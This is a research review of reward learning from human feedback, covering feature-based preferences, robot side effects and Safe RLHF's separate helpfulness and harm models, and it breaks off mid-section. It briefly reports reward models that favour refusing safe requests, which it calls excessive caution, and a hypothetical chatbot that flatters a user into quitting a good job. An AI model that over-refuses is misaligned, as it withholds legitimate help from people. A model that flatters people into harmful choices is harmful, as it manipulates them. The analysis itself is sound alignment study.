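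### Treating silence as an answer

People who explain a choice usually leave out what didn't matter to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use that habit to get more training data from each answer. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms, each with six features: texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell.

The reward model learns from the overall choice through the usual comparison loss. If the person prefers mushroom A to mushroom B, and R is the model's total score, the loss is

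comparison loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))) )

This is small when the model scores A well above B. The person also answers a separate question about each feature, such as which mushroom has the better color. The feature loss applies the same expression to each feature's own score and adds up the results. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) · comparison loss + λ · feature loss

Of the values that Peng and colleagues tried for λ, 0.5 worked best most consistently.

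The feature loss teaches the model which value of a feature is better, but not how much that feature matters relative to the others. This is useful for mushrooms, because people differ on whether they like zesty ones. It would help little with the tea robot, whose developer already knows that an intact vase is better than a broken one and needs to know how many extra seconds the robot should take to keep it intact.

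The relative weights come from a further step that Peng and colleagues call pragmatic augmentation. The person describes which features mattered, and the program treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to the choice. It then makes new training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the verdict the same.

In their example with two features, mushroom A is (0, 1) and mushroom B is (10, 2). The person prefers A and names only the first feature, which might be the amount of poison, as the reason. The program then swaps the values of the second feature and records that (0, 2) is better than (10, 1), a comparison the person never made.

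Suppose one scoring rule puts a weight of −0.2 on poison and 0 on the second feature, while another ignores poison and puts −2 on the second feature. Both rules score A two points above B, so the original pair can't distinguish them, and each has a comparison loss of 0.13. On the new pair, the first rule still scores the preferred mushroom two points higher, but the second scores it two points lower and has a loss of 2.13.

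The swap also pulls the weight of the second feature toward zero. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the preferred mushroom leads by −10w₁ − w₂ on the original pair and by −10w₁ + w₂ on the new one. Moving w₂ away from zero raises one lead and lowers the other by the same amount. The lower lead adds more to the loss than the higher lead removes, so the best value of w₂ is 0.

If the person leaves u of the six features unmentioned, the program can swap any combination of them, which gives up to 2^u − 1 new pairs.

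| Features that affect the true score | Features left unmentioned | New pairs from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 | up to 31 |
| 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 | up to 7 |
| 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues chose a fairly cautious version of the swap. It uses only values that appear in the pair and assumes that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to this choice. A bolder version would assume that they are irrelevant in general and fill in any possible value. Even the cautious version assumes more than Basu and colleagues' formula does, because when several features go unmentioned, swapping them all at once implies that the named features outweigh all the others combined.

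The results in simulation mostly follow the table. Peng and colleagues tested all three shares with a simulated person who answered every question correctly. At each share, the model trained on comparisons, feature ratings and descriptions together learned accurate scores from the fewest pairs, and the model trained on comparisons alone did worst. The combined model's advantage was largest when few features counted. They also report that augmentation helped at all three shares. That is hard to explain at 100 percent, where a person who names every relevant feature has named them all, leaving none to swap.

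They also tried descriptions that real people had written for an earlier experiment on choosing flights. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of which of the eight features were relevant. The descriptions were untidy, but the full method still needed fewer pairs than learning from comparisons alone.

To study the effort involved, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. Each person answered 30 queries about mushrooms. One group gave only comparisons, another also rated the features, and the third also described which features were important.

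People who rated every feature took longer (p = 0.03), found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01) than people who only gave comparisons. Those who described the important features showed no significant difference on any of these measures, and the models trained on their answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

Twelve people per group are too few to show that describing features takes no extra time. Peng and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With groups this size, such a test has about a three in four chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and about a three in ten chance of detecting half that. The finding that rating every feature takes longer is also weak, since its t value of 1.86 would not reach the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-tailed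 test. It's also not entirely clear what the third group did. Peng and colleagues say it gave a description as well as the feature ratings, but they interpret the result as if describing had replaced rating every feature. If people did both and still took no longer than those who only compared mushrooms, chance is the most likely explanation.

Peng and colleagues gave participants a scoring rule, taught them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it, and asked for preferences according to the rule. Participants could find the important features by reading the rule, so they weren't reporting their own reasons. The study therefore shows that people can report a reason they have been given. Someone who has just watched a robot pass a vase has to work out the reason first, which could take longer and go wrong more often.

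### Marking part of the picture

Trainers often judge a single action that the agent has already taken, rather than comparing two. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the trainer watches a recording of a game, presses one key for a good action and another for a bad one, and marks the part of the image that mattered. Software detects and tracks the objects on the screen. In a driving game, it highlights every car and lane, and the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

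The agent's neural network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. The verdict adjusts these values through a training term, or loss:

good action: loss = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a)

bad action: loss = Q(s, a) − Q(s, next best action) + 0.05

The loss for a good action is zero once the network ranks that action highest. The loss for a bad action applies only while the network ranks it highest, and pushes its value at least 0.05 below that of the next best action.

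To use the mark, the program makes five copies of the image and blurs everything outside the marked region by a different amount in each. (The printed equation blurs the marked region instead, but the text and the example image are correct.) It applies the verdict to the original and the copies. It also adds an invariance loss, the average difference between the action values for the original image and those for the blurred copies. The combined loss is the verdict loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss. The agent also continues to learn from the game's score.

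With a simulated trainer, the marks reduced the feedback needed by about 35 percent in a taxi game and in Pong. In the driving game, the agent reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while an earlier method that used only verdicts took 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding the marks made no difference. Blurring or cropping whole images while ignoring the marks did not help in any game, so the benefit came from knowing which parts mattered.

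Guan and colleagues also measured how much time the marks added, with three graduate students as trainers. In up to 30 minutes on the driving game, the students gave an average of 2,405 verdicts without marks or 2,026 with them, so each marked verdict took about 19 percent longer. If marks also reduce the number of verdicts needed by 30 percent, as in the simulations, the total time falls by about 17 percent (0.70 × 1.19 = 0.83). The agents trained with marks did clearly better after the same half hour, which fits that estimate, although three trainers are very few. The marks also took unusually little work, because the software had already found the objects and each key press covered all the frames shown over 1.8 seconds.

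None of these games scored side effects. A mark also gives the robot less information than a named feature. If the tea robot's owner draws a box around the vase, the robot learns where to look, but not whether it was too close to the vase or moving too fast.

### Naming the feature before the answer

In all these methods, the trainer tells the robot which feature mattered. The robot can instead name a feature in advance and ask the trainer to judge that feature alone. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built such a system in *Asking Smarter Questions*, using a diagnosis from their earlier paper.

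*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with people who teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task. Someone showing it how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at widely varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy to control it. In the model, a feature's influence on the demonstrations is its weight multiplied by the attention it receives, so when attention is zero, any weight fits the data equally well. The program flags features that vary widely between demonstrations as neglected, and a language model screens out those irrelevant to the task.

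In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot keeps what it has learned about the features that the person controlled well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. It then repeatedly shows the person two motions and asks which is better, choosing each pair so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Nearly all of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the two motions tend to differ in those. The robot can also add an explanation, such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and ask the person to focus on that.

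The simulations cover two scenes, one with a stove and one with a coffee cup, and 20 combinations of neglected features. Without the explanation, resetting the neglected weights improved the learned behavior over the standard method of choosing pairs by an average of 13.0 percent after five queries and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest of these gains was 30.8 percent, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

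In simulation, adding the explanation sometimes made the results worse. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. The robot can't learn from an answer about the laptop alone how much laptop clearance to give up for a steadier cup. As the weight on the neglected feature grew, the other weights had to shrink because the total size of the weights was limited.

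Merker and colleagues then tested the system on 12 people. Each person answered ten queries on each of two tasks, under every combination of reset or unreset weights and an explanation from the robot or none. Resetting the weights and adding the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two together did best. Explanations also significantly reduced the trainers' average workload, from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

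The test conditions favored the method. The researchers told the system which feature had been neglected, so the study doesn't measure what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. They also reminded participants of all four goals before each condition. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. The program assumes that an answer given after an explanation depends only on the named feature. If a participant also considers the tilt of the cup, leakage occurs again because the program records that preference as one about the laptop.

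### When a better pair replaces the reason

A reason label is unnecessary when two runs differ in only one feature, because the verdict must then be about that feature. But such a pair gives only the direction of the preference, not its strength.

The developer learns more from a pair that trades time against damage, and the owner doesn't have to give a reason for that choice either. By the two-feature formula, one comparison on such a pair is as informative as one named feature on a pair where a single run has both faults. Suppose b is between 0 and 600 seconds. A developer can ask whether the owner would rather wait 300 seconds or lose the vase, and then halve the remaining range with each further question. Six error-free answers narrow the range to less than ten seconds. This works only if the owner weighs both faults, so the robot shouldn't ask the owner to consider only the vase.

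To do this, a developer must be able to produce the right pairs. Merker and colleagues selected theirs from a bank of simulated motions, but some kinds were still scarce. In a kitchen where a robot arm carried a knife past a cat and a stove, few motions stayed clear of both, so the robot had few pairs from which to learn to balance the two. After ten queries, the standard method still carried the knife close to the cat if the cat had been neglected in the demonstrations. A robot that learns from complaints about its ordinary work can't choose its pairs, so a named feature or a marked region is an easier way to get the same information.

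### A side effect the trainer did not notice

A trainer may not mention a feature because she thought it unimportant or because she never saw it. Suppose the tea robot arrives ten seconds late and has scratched the floor behind the sofa. Its sensors record the scratch, but the owner hasn't seen it. She would gladly wait 300 seconds to avoid a scratch. She compares this run with one that was on time and did no damage, prefers the second, and gives "too slow" as the reason.

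| Method | Inference from the silence | Lesson about scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | None | None, except that the clean run was better |
| Basu and colleagues | The delay counted for more than the scratch | A scratch probably costs less than ten seconds |
| Peng and colleagues | The scratch didn't affect the choice | An on-time run with a scratch beats a late run without one |
| Guan and colleagues (if she marks only the clock) | The floor is irrelevant | Action values should be the same when the floor is blurred |

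Only the bare comparison teaches the robot nothing false. The owner's reason was honest and accurate, but it made the robot's penalty for scratches worse. Peng and colleagues' swap is especially harmful here because it creates a verdict the owner would reject if asked.

Repeating the question doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose the owner judges many such pairs, naming the scratch whenever she notices it and the delay whenever she doesn't. Each answer adds an artificial pair that compares a ten-second delay with a scratch, and the model learns the ranking that most of these pairs support. It therefore learns that a scratch is worse than a ten-second delay only if she notices more than half the scratches. Basu and colleagues' formula leads to the same result. The learned penalty then reflects how visible the damage is, not how much the owner minds it, as it should.

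Other methods build in the same assumption. In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (Gopalakrishnan and Soni, 2020), a simulated user rates items and names the features it liked and disliked, and the model includes only the features named so far. A scratch that nobody mentions would have no weight. *Masked IRL* (2025), by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, applies the idea to instructions. A language model reads a command such as "Stay away from the laptop" and hides every part of the robot's situation except the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. Training then makes the reward independent of whatever is hidden, which would include a vase on the same table.

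More bare verdicts wouldn't show how bad the scratch really is either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both kinds produce verdicts close to 50–50. If δ is the true difference in value and β is the attention it receives, the number of verdicts needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/(β²δ²). With a tenth of the attention, it takes a hundred times as many verdicts, and with no attention, no number is enough. Choosing better pairs to compare helps only if it changes what people notice.

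Merker and colleagues' explanation changes what people notice. If the robot says it's unsure about the floor, the owner will probably look behind the sofa. But the robot must first have identified the floor as possibly relevant, and its screening step makes that less likely. The prompt tells the language model to label a feature irrelevant when it is unclear whether the feature would matter, as is the case for many side effects. In the earlier study, where people guided the arm by hand, Merker and colleagues also found that once the robot had named one feature, people controlled the others less consistently. An owner who is watching the laptop may likewise be less likely to notice a scratch.

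The safest way to avoid misreading silence is to ask about every possible side effect each time, but Peng and colleagues' participants found similar feature-by-feature rating slow and frustrating. A less demanding option, which none of these studies tested, is to exempt side-effect features from the silence rule. The program would swap or blur only task features, and would reduce the penalty for a scratch only after the trainer had seen one and said it didn't matter. With six features, one named and two exempt, each answer would yield up to 7 artificial pairs instead of 31. The robot would learn its task more slowly, but the trainer's silence would no longer lower its penalty for scratching the floor.

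## Separate labels and models for helpfulness and harm

People can judge a chatbot's answer on only its helpfulness and its harmfulness, which is a coarser split than rating it feature by feature. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this split to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trained a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm, then used both to train Alpaca-7B, a small open language model.

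When a chatbot answers one of the example questions, how to become a serial killer, the harm comes from doing the task well rather than from breaking something along the way. That harm isn't quite a side effect, but the attribution problem is much the same, since a disapproved answer may be unhelpful, harmful or both.

### Two rankings and a safety label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the labeling procedure that Dai and colleagues used. An annotator first checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Annotators then rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking is supposed to ignore harm, so accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would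 rank high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness.

For a question with four answers, this means 56 category checks and two rankings, while ordinary RLHF needs one ranking. Dai and colleagues don't report how long the labeling took, but preparing for it took considerable work. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90 percent accuracy against the researchers' answer keys. The researchers also wrote two guides, because early consultations suggested that annotators might struggle to judge the two qualities separately.

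### The losses for one pair

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness ranking through the same comparison loss that Peng and colleagues used: −log σ(R(B) − R(A)) if annotators find answer B more helpful than answer A, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The cost model C has a similar term for the harm ranking and an added classification term for each safety label. If B is also the more harmful answer, the loss is

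cost loss = −log σ(C(B) − C(A)) − log σ(s_A·C(A)) − log σ(s_B·C(B))

Here s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe.

In the serial killer example, answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is more complete and better organized. B is therefore more helpful and more harmful. Suppose the partly trained models give the scores R(A) = 0.5, R(B) = 2, C(A) = −1 and C(B) = 2.

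| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model: B is more helpful | −log σ(2 − 0.5) | 0.20 |
| Cost model: B is more harmful | −log σ(2 − (−1)) | 0.05 |
| Cost model: A is safe | −log σ(1) | 0.31 |
| Cost model: B is harmful | −log σ(2) | 0.13 |

All four losses are small, because each model has to fit only one of the two facts. Now suppose an annotator gives a single overall verdict and prefers the refusal. A single reward model that scores B 1.5 points above A then has a loss of 1.70. Training lowers B's score, and may do so partly by reducing the reward for completeness and clear structure, which weren't the problem.

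The classification terms give the cost model a meaningful zero by pushing the costs of safe answers below it and those of harmful answers above it. If both costs were 3 points higher, the ranking term would stay at 0.05, because it depends only on their difference. But the safe answer would have a cost of 2, and the total cost loss would rise from 0.49 to 2.18.

Both models start from the same 7-billion-parameter language model and read the whole question and answer. Nothing restricts the cost model to features related to harm. If harmful answers in the data tend to be long, the cost model may learn to penalize length, and only long answers labeled "safe" would push against this in training.

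### A cap on average harm

A developer could combine the two models with a fixed weight, as in the tea robot's objective. Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm instead:

maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developers choose the margin d. It was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. This is a weaker limit because some answers can still have a cost above zero. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average exactly −3.

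To enforce the limit, the program trains the language model to maximize average R − λ·(average C + d). The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the program adjusts as training proceeds:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average C + d)

λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which makes harm count for more, and falls when the average cost is under it. If λ is 1 and α is 0.01, as in the first round, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ to about 1.02 in one update.

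After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45 percent of the model's answers to the evaluation questions harmful, down from 53.08 percent for the original Alpaca. Human raters also found the answers more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, researchers added new questions designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement resulted from the whole procedure, not just the separate labels.

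### Whether the separate labels are cleaner

To test the labels themselves, Dai and colleagues had annotators give one overall preference on the answers from the first round. Annotators agreed with each other less often on this overall preference than on either helpfulness or harm judged separately. The table also shows the agreement rates in the BeaverTails data. The table's last column rescales each rate so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance, assuming each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, and 1 is perfect agreement.

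| Source | Judgment | Agreement | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues | Harmlessness | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues | One combined judgment | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Ji and colleagues | Helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Ji and colleagues | Harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Ji and colleagues | Safe or harmful | 81.68% | 0.63 |

Dai and colleagues don't report a margin of error or how many pairs they used to calculate their rates. If the pairs were independent, the smaller gap, between 66.53 and 61.65 percent, would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with about 740 pairs in each condition. That isn't many for a project of this size, so the gap is probably real.

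It may not be typical, because in BeaverTails, which uses the same separate rankings, agreement was about as low as for Dai and colleagues' combined judgment. The answers and possibly the annotators differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that agreement can vary between data sets by as much as separation seems to raise it. The most consistent label in the table is the yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer is harmful. Similarly, the first-round cost model correctly classified 95.62 percent of test answers as safe or harmful, but correctly ranked only 74.47 percent of pairs.

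Agreement between annotators is also an indirect measure of attribution. If every annotator marked harmful answers down for helpfulness, they would agree perfectly even though harm had completely leaked into the helpfulness labels. Agreement with the researchers is more relevant, since the researchers knew what each label was supposed to mean. It was at least 90 percent for the separate labels and below 80 percent for the combined judgment. But the researchers rejected any batch below 90 percent, which partly explains the higher figure.

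Dai and colleagues also used ordinary RLHF to train a model on the combined judgments. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate labels, because the Safe RLHF model also had the safety labels, a second learned model and the adjustable λ, any of which could explain the difference.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later data set from the same group, has the same problem. The group collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same answers and trained three versions of Alpaca. The table shows how often each version beat the model it was trained from.

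| Starting model | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every row, by up to six points, but Ji and colleagues again used ordinary RLHF for the combined labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones. The combined labels also did well on harmlessness here, so the large gap that Dai and colleagues found may depend on the data.

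Dai and colleagues did test the training method separately. They kept the separate labels and both models but trained on R − ν·C, with the weight ν fixed at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but still not as well as the adjustable λ. GPT-4 judged these results. In the instructions that Dai and colleagues print for its harmlessness ratings, GPT-4 is also told to favor answers that follow the user's instructions and, once an answer is safe, to look for more helpful information. If they used the same instructions here, the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness.

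Dai and colleagues don't report the reverse experiment, which would change the labels and keep the training method the same. The closest substitute would be comparing the model trained on combined judgments with the fixed-weight models, since each optimizes one unchanging score. They plot these models on the same chart but don't discuss that comparison.

### Keeping the finer reasons

An annotator who marks a response as a privacy violation gives a fairly precise reason for disapproving of it, but Safe RLHF discards that reason before training. It reduces the 14 harm categories to a single label, safe or harmful, and its cost model outputs a single number. So a developer can't set a stricter limit for self-harm than for insults, and a model's average cost can stay the same when it gets better on one and worse on the other.

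Merging the categories also brings back some of the problem that separate labels were meant to solve. An annotator who compares an insulting answer with one that reveals a home address has to weigh two different kinds of harm in one judgment. This may be why annotators agreed less on harmlessness than on helpfulness in both data sets.

PKU-SafeRLHF sorts harm into 19 categories and three levels of severity, but its cost model learns only from harm rankings and safe-or-harmful labels. Ji and colleagues used the finer labels to train a filter instead. The filter identified the right severity level 85 percent of the time and exactly the right set of categories 71.3 percent, so a model can learn a good deal from these labels.

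An earlier system did use the finer reasons in training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with 23 short rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had. A single reward model took a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimated the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. The same model could therefore cover all the rules and still give a separate estimate for each.

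Glaese and colleagues compared specific with general labels more carefully than Dai and colleagues did. Raters judged the same 1,078 conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule about harmful statements. The chatbot was the prompted language model from which Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow, and it had not yet been trained on the rules. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. The 95 percent confidence intervals nearly overlap (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46).

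They then trained two classifiers on about 380 of these conversations, using the same annotations. One was trained on labels that specified the rule, and the other on labels that recorded only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. The probability that a classifier scores a conversation with a violation above one without was 0.85 for the rule-based classifier and 0.77 for the general one. The rule-based classifier still reached 0.81 with half the training data, so specifying the rule helped more than doubling the number of conversations. However, the classifiers also produced their answers differently, which may account for part of the gap.

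The specific labels took more work. Each rater judged at most five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue, so checking one conversation against all 23 rules would take at least five raters.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each type of error in long answers to factual questions. One model checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. Another checks each sentence for factual errors, and a third scores the whole answer for missing information. The reward used in training is the sum of the three scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

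### When one reward model learns both objectives

These systems are three or four years old, but researchers still use the basic split. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Recent work has also looked more closely at what goes wrong when a single model learns both.

In June 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, reported an experiment with 54 reward models. They used a public data set with separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Some models learned from one part and some from both. Each comparison concerned only one objective, so the experiment tests the effect of merging the models rather than the effect of merging the labels. The table shows how often the models gave the better answer the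 higher score. (The averages are simple means of the published results.)

| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both | Trained on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 96% | 42% | 0% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99% | 87% | 19% |
| Answer safe requests that sound unsafe | 6% | 64% | 91% |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tests | 71% | 61% | 31% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 44% | 50% | 51% |

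The mixed models were almost as good on helpfulness as the specialized ones, so nearly all the average loss was on harmlessness. On dangerous requests, they ranked the wrong answer higher more than half the time. But the models trained only on harmlessness favored refusal even when a request was safe, so part of what the mixed models lost was excessive caution.

Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the interference to shared neurons. In each model, they selected the 10 percent of neurons most active on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by at most slightly more than a point.

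They also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialized model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialized models tended to push the results in opposite directions, with an average score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On helpfulness tests, the score was −0.04, so there is little evidence of a conflict.

The experiment supports training separate models only indirectly, because Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test whether adding the scores of two specialized models works better than using one mixed model. They also used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones may have more capacity to keep the two objectives separate.

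### The weights between the models

Training separate models moves the conflict to the point where their scores are combined. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step improves an objective if its score has a positive covariance with the combined score across the model's current answers, and worsens it if the covariance is negative.

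Suppose R measures helpfulness and H measures harmlessness, each with variance 1, and their correlation is −0.6 because the more helpful answers tend to be more harmful. If the combined score is R + ν·H, the covariances are

helpfulness: 1 − 0.6ν

harmlessness: ν − 0.6

Both objectives improve only if ν is between 0.6 and about 1.67. At a correlation of −0.9, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.11. The correlation can change as training changes the answers, so a fixed weight that works at the start may later make one objective worse. This could explain why fixed weights did worse than an adjustable λ in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

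But adjusting the weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems, including fixed weights and a Lagrange multiplier. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, only fixed weights caused interference. Lu and Jiang's own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls too low. With this method, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 14.9 with fixed weights.

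Even if a method combined the scores without interference, someone would have to decide how much each one should count. Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the other two unchanged. According to their reward models, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76 to 86 percent, while the share of sentence parts without relevance errors fell from 64 to 43 percent. Nobody can tell from the error labels which version is better. In Sparrow, the rule score is an average over all 23 rules, so breaking one rule lowers it by only about 4 percent, even if the violation is certain and serious.

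In Safe RLHF, developers choose a limit, d, instead of a weight. The multiplier λ takes the place of b in the tea robot's objective, but it depends on that limit rather than on anyone's stated preference.

The combined judgments that Dai and colleagues treat as inferior contain some of the information that separate labels lack, as the tea robot owner's overall verdicts would. Annotators may have agreed less on the combined judgments partly because they weigh help against risk differently. Separate labels avoid that disagreement by leaving the developer to decide how to weigh the two.

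### Faults outside the list

Separate models can only penalize faults that somebody thought to ask about. Raters who had the list of specific rules in front of them tried to make Sparrow's starting model, the prompted language model without rule training, say something harmful of any kind. At least 19 of the 566 conversations (about 3 percent) contained harms that none of those rules covered. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their 19 categories may not cover every type of harm.

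In Safe RLHF, an unlisted fault can do more damage than a missing label would. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user into quitting a good job. None of the 14 categories clearly applies, so an annotator who follows the guidelines labels the answer safe. The classification term then trains the cost model to give flattery a cost below zero, and the ranking may reward it as helpful. As with the unnoticed scratch on the floor, the program treats the absence of a complaint as evidence that nothing was wrong.

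Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general harm rule as a catch-all. Raters can then flag a harmful answer that breaks none of the specific rules, and the developer can use those cases to write new ones. Until then, a flag under the general rule is another verdict without a reason, and someone has to read the conversation to find out what was wrong with the answer.

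## Written reasons for rejecting an agent's step

To train an agent on a written reason such as "You cut the corner and hit the vase", a developer first has to convert the sentence into numbers. A program can parse it into features or categories. The developer can instead have the model revise its output in response and train it on the revision, or reward the agent for avoiding the fault described in the sentence.

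### From a sentence to a training signal

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built an early system that parses free text. For each message, it extracts a sentiment score ζ, which is negative for criticism, and a list f of the features that the message is about. It then looks for feature weights w that explain the sentiment:

ζ ≈ f·w

The contents of f depend on the kind of message. "Good job" refers to everything the robot just did, so f includes every feature of that run. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" refers to a specific feature, being in the kitchen, so f includes that feature.

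Suppose the tea robot arrives late and breaks a vase, and the owner's message has a sentiment of −16. If she writes "Bad run", f is split equally between lateness and breakage. With Sumers and colleagues' settings, both weights move from 0 to −15.4. If she writes "Breaking the vase was bad", the weight on breakage moves to −15.7 and the weight on lateness stays at 0.

People who are free to write any feedback they like often leave out the reason. Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one taught the other which colored shapes to collect. About 63 percent of rounds contained general praise or criticism, and only 34 percent contained a description of the features that mattered. Criticism of a specific feature was so rare that a neural network trained on the messages misinterpreted it.

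The most successful program had two extra rules. It treated a bare mention of a feature as praise, and it lowered the weight on every feature the teacher left out. These rules raised its average score from 34.7 to 42.8 percent of the maximum, close to the 44.3 percent human learners reached. They suit teachers who name what they like, but after a complaint about the vase, the second rule would push the weight on lateness down to about −29, well below the weight on breakage.

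A model can also learn from written feedback by revising its output, which requires no list of features. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model writes several revisions of its output in response to written feedback. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback, and the model trains on that revision. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), summaries revised with feedback beat the originals 63.9 percent of the time, but summaries revised without feedback beat them 59.4 percent of the time, so most of the gain came from making a second attempt.

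Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine revision with reinforcement learning. A small model answers a question, a larger model criticizes the answer, and the small model revises it. Training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original question alone, since nobody will be there to criticize a first attempt when the model is in use. Each revision has the weight

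weight = score of the revision − average score of the first attempts

If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the revisions only with each other would give each a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

On a logic puzzle, this method reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 37 percent for training on scores alone. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was smaller, from 52.6 to 54.8 percent. The model did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with only a statement of whether the answer was correct.

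This method could easily miss side effects. Suppose the score covers only delivery, and every first attempt delivers the tea but breaks a vase. A revision that avoids breaking the vase scores no higher, so its weight is zero. By default, the exchange also stops as soon as an answer scores as correct, so the larger model would never criticize those runs. Even if the score also covered broken vases, the robot would learn a better route rather than a separate side-effect penalty that a developer could transfer to a painting robot.

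### Why operators rejected a copilot's suggestions

Before training on rejections, a developer needs to know how many of them concern a fault. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) investigates this for a copilot that suggests a support operator's next action, such as sending a reply or closing the chat. The operator either accepts the suggestion or does something else. Over four days, operators rejected 9,370 suggestions without recording why.

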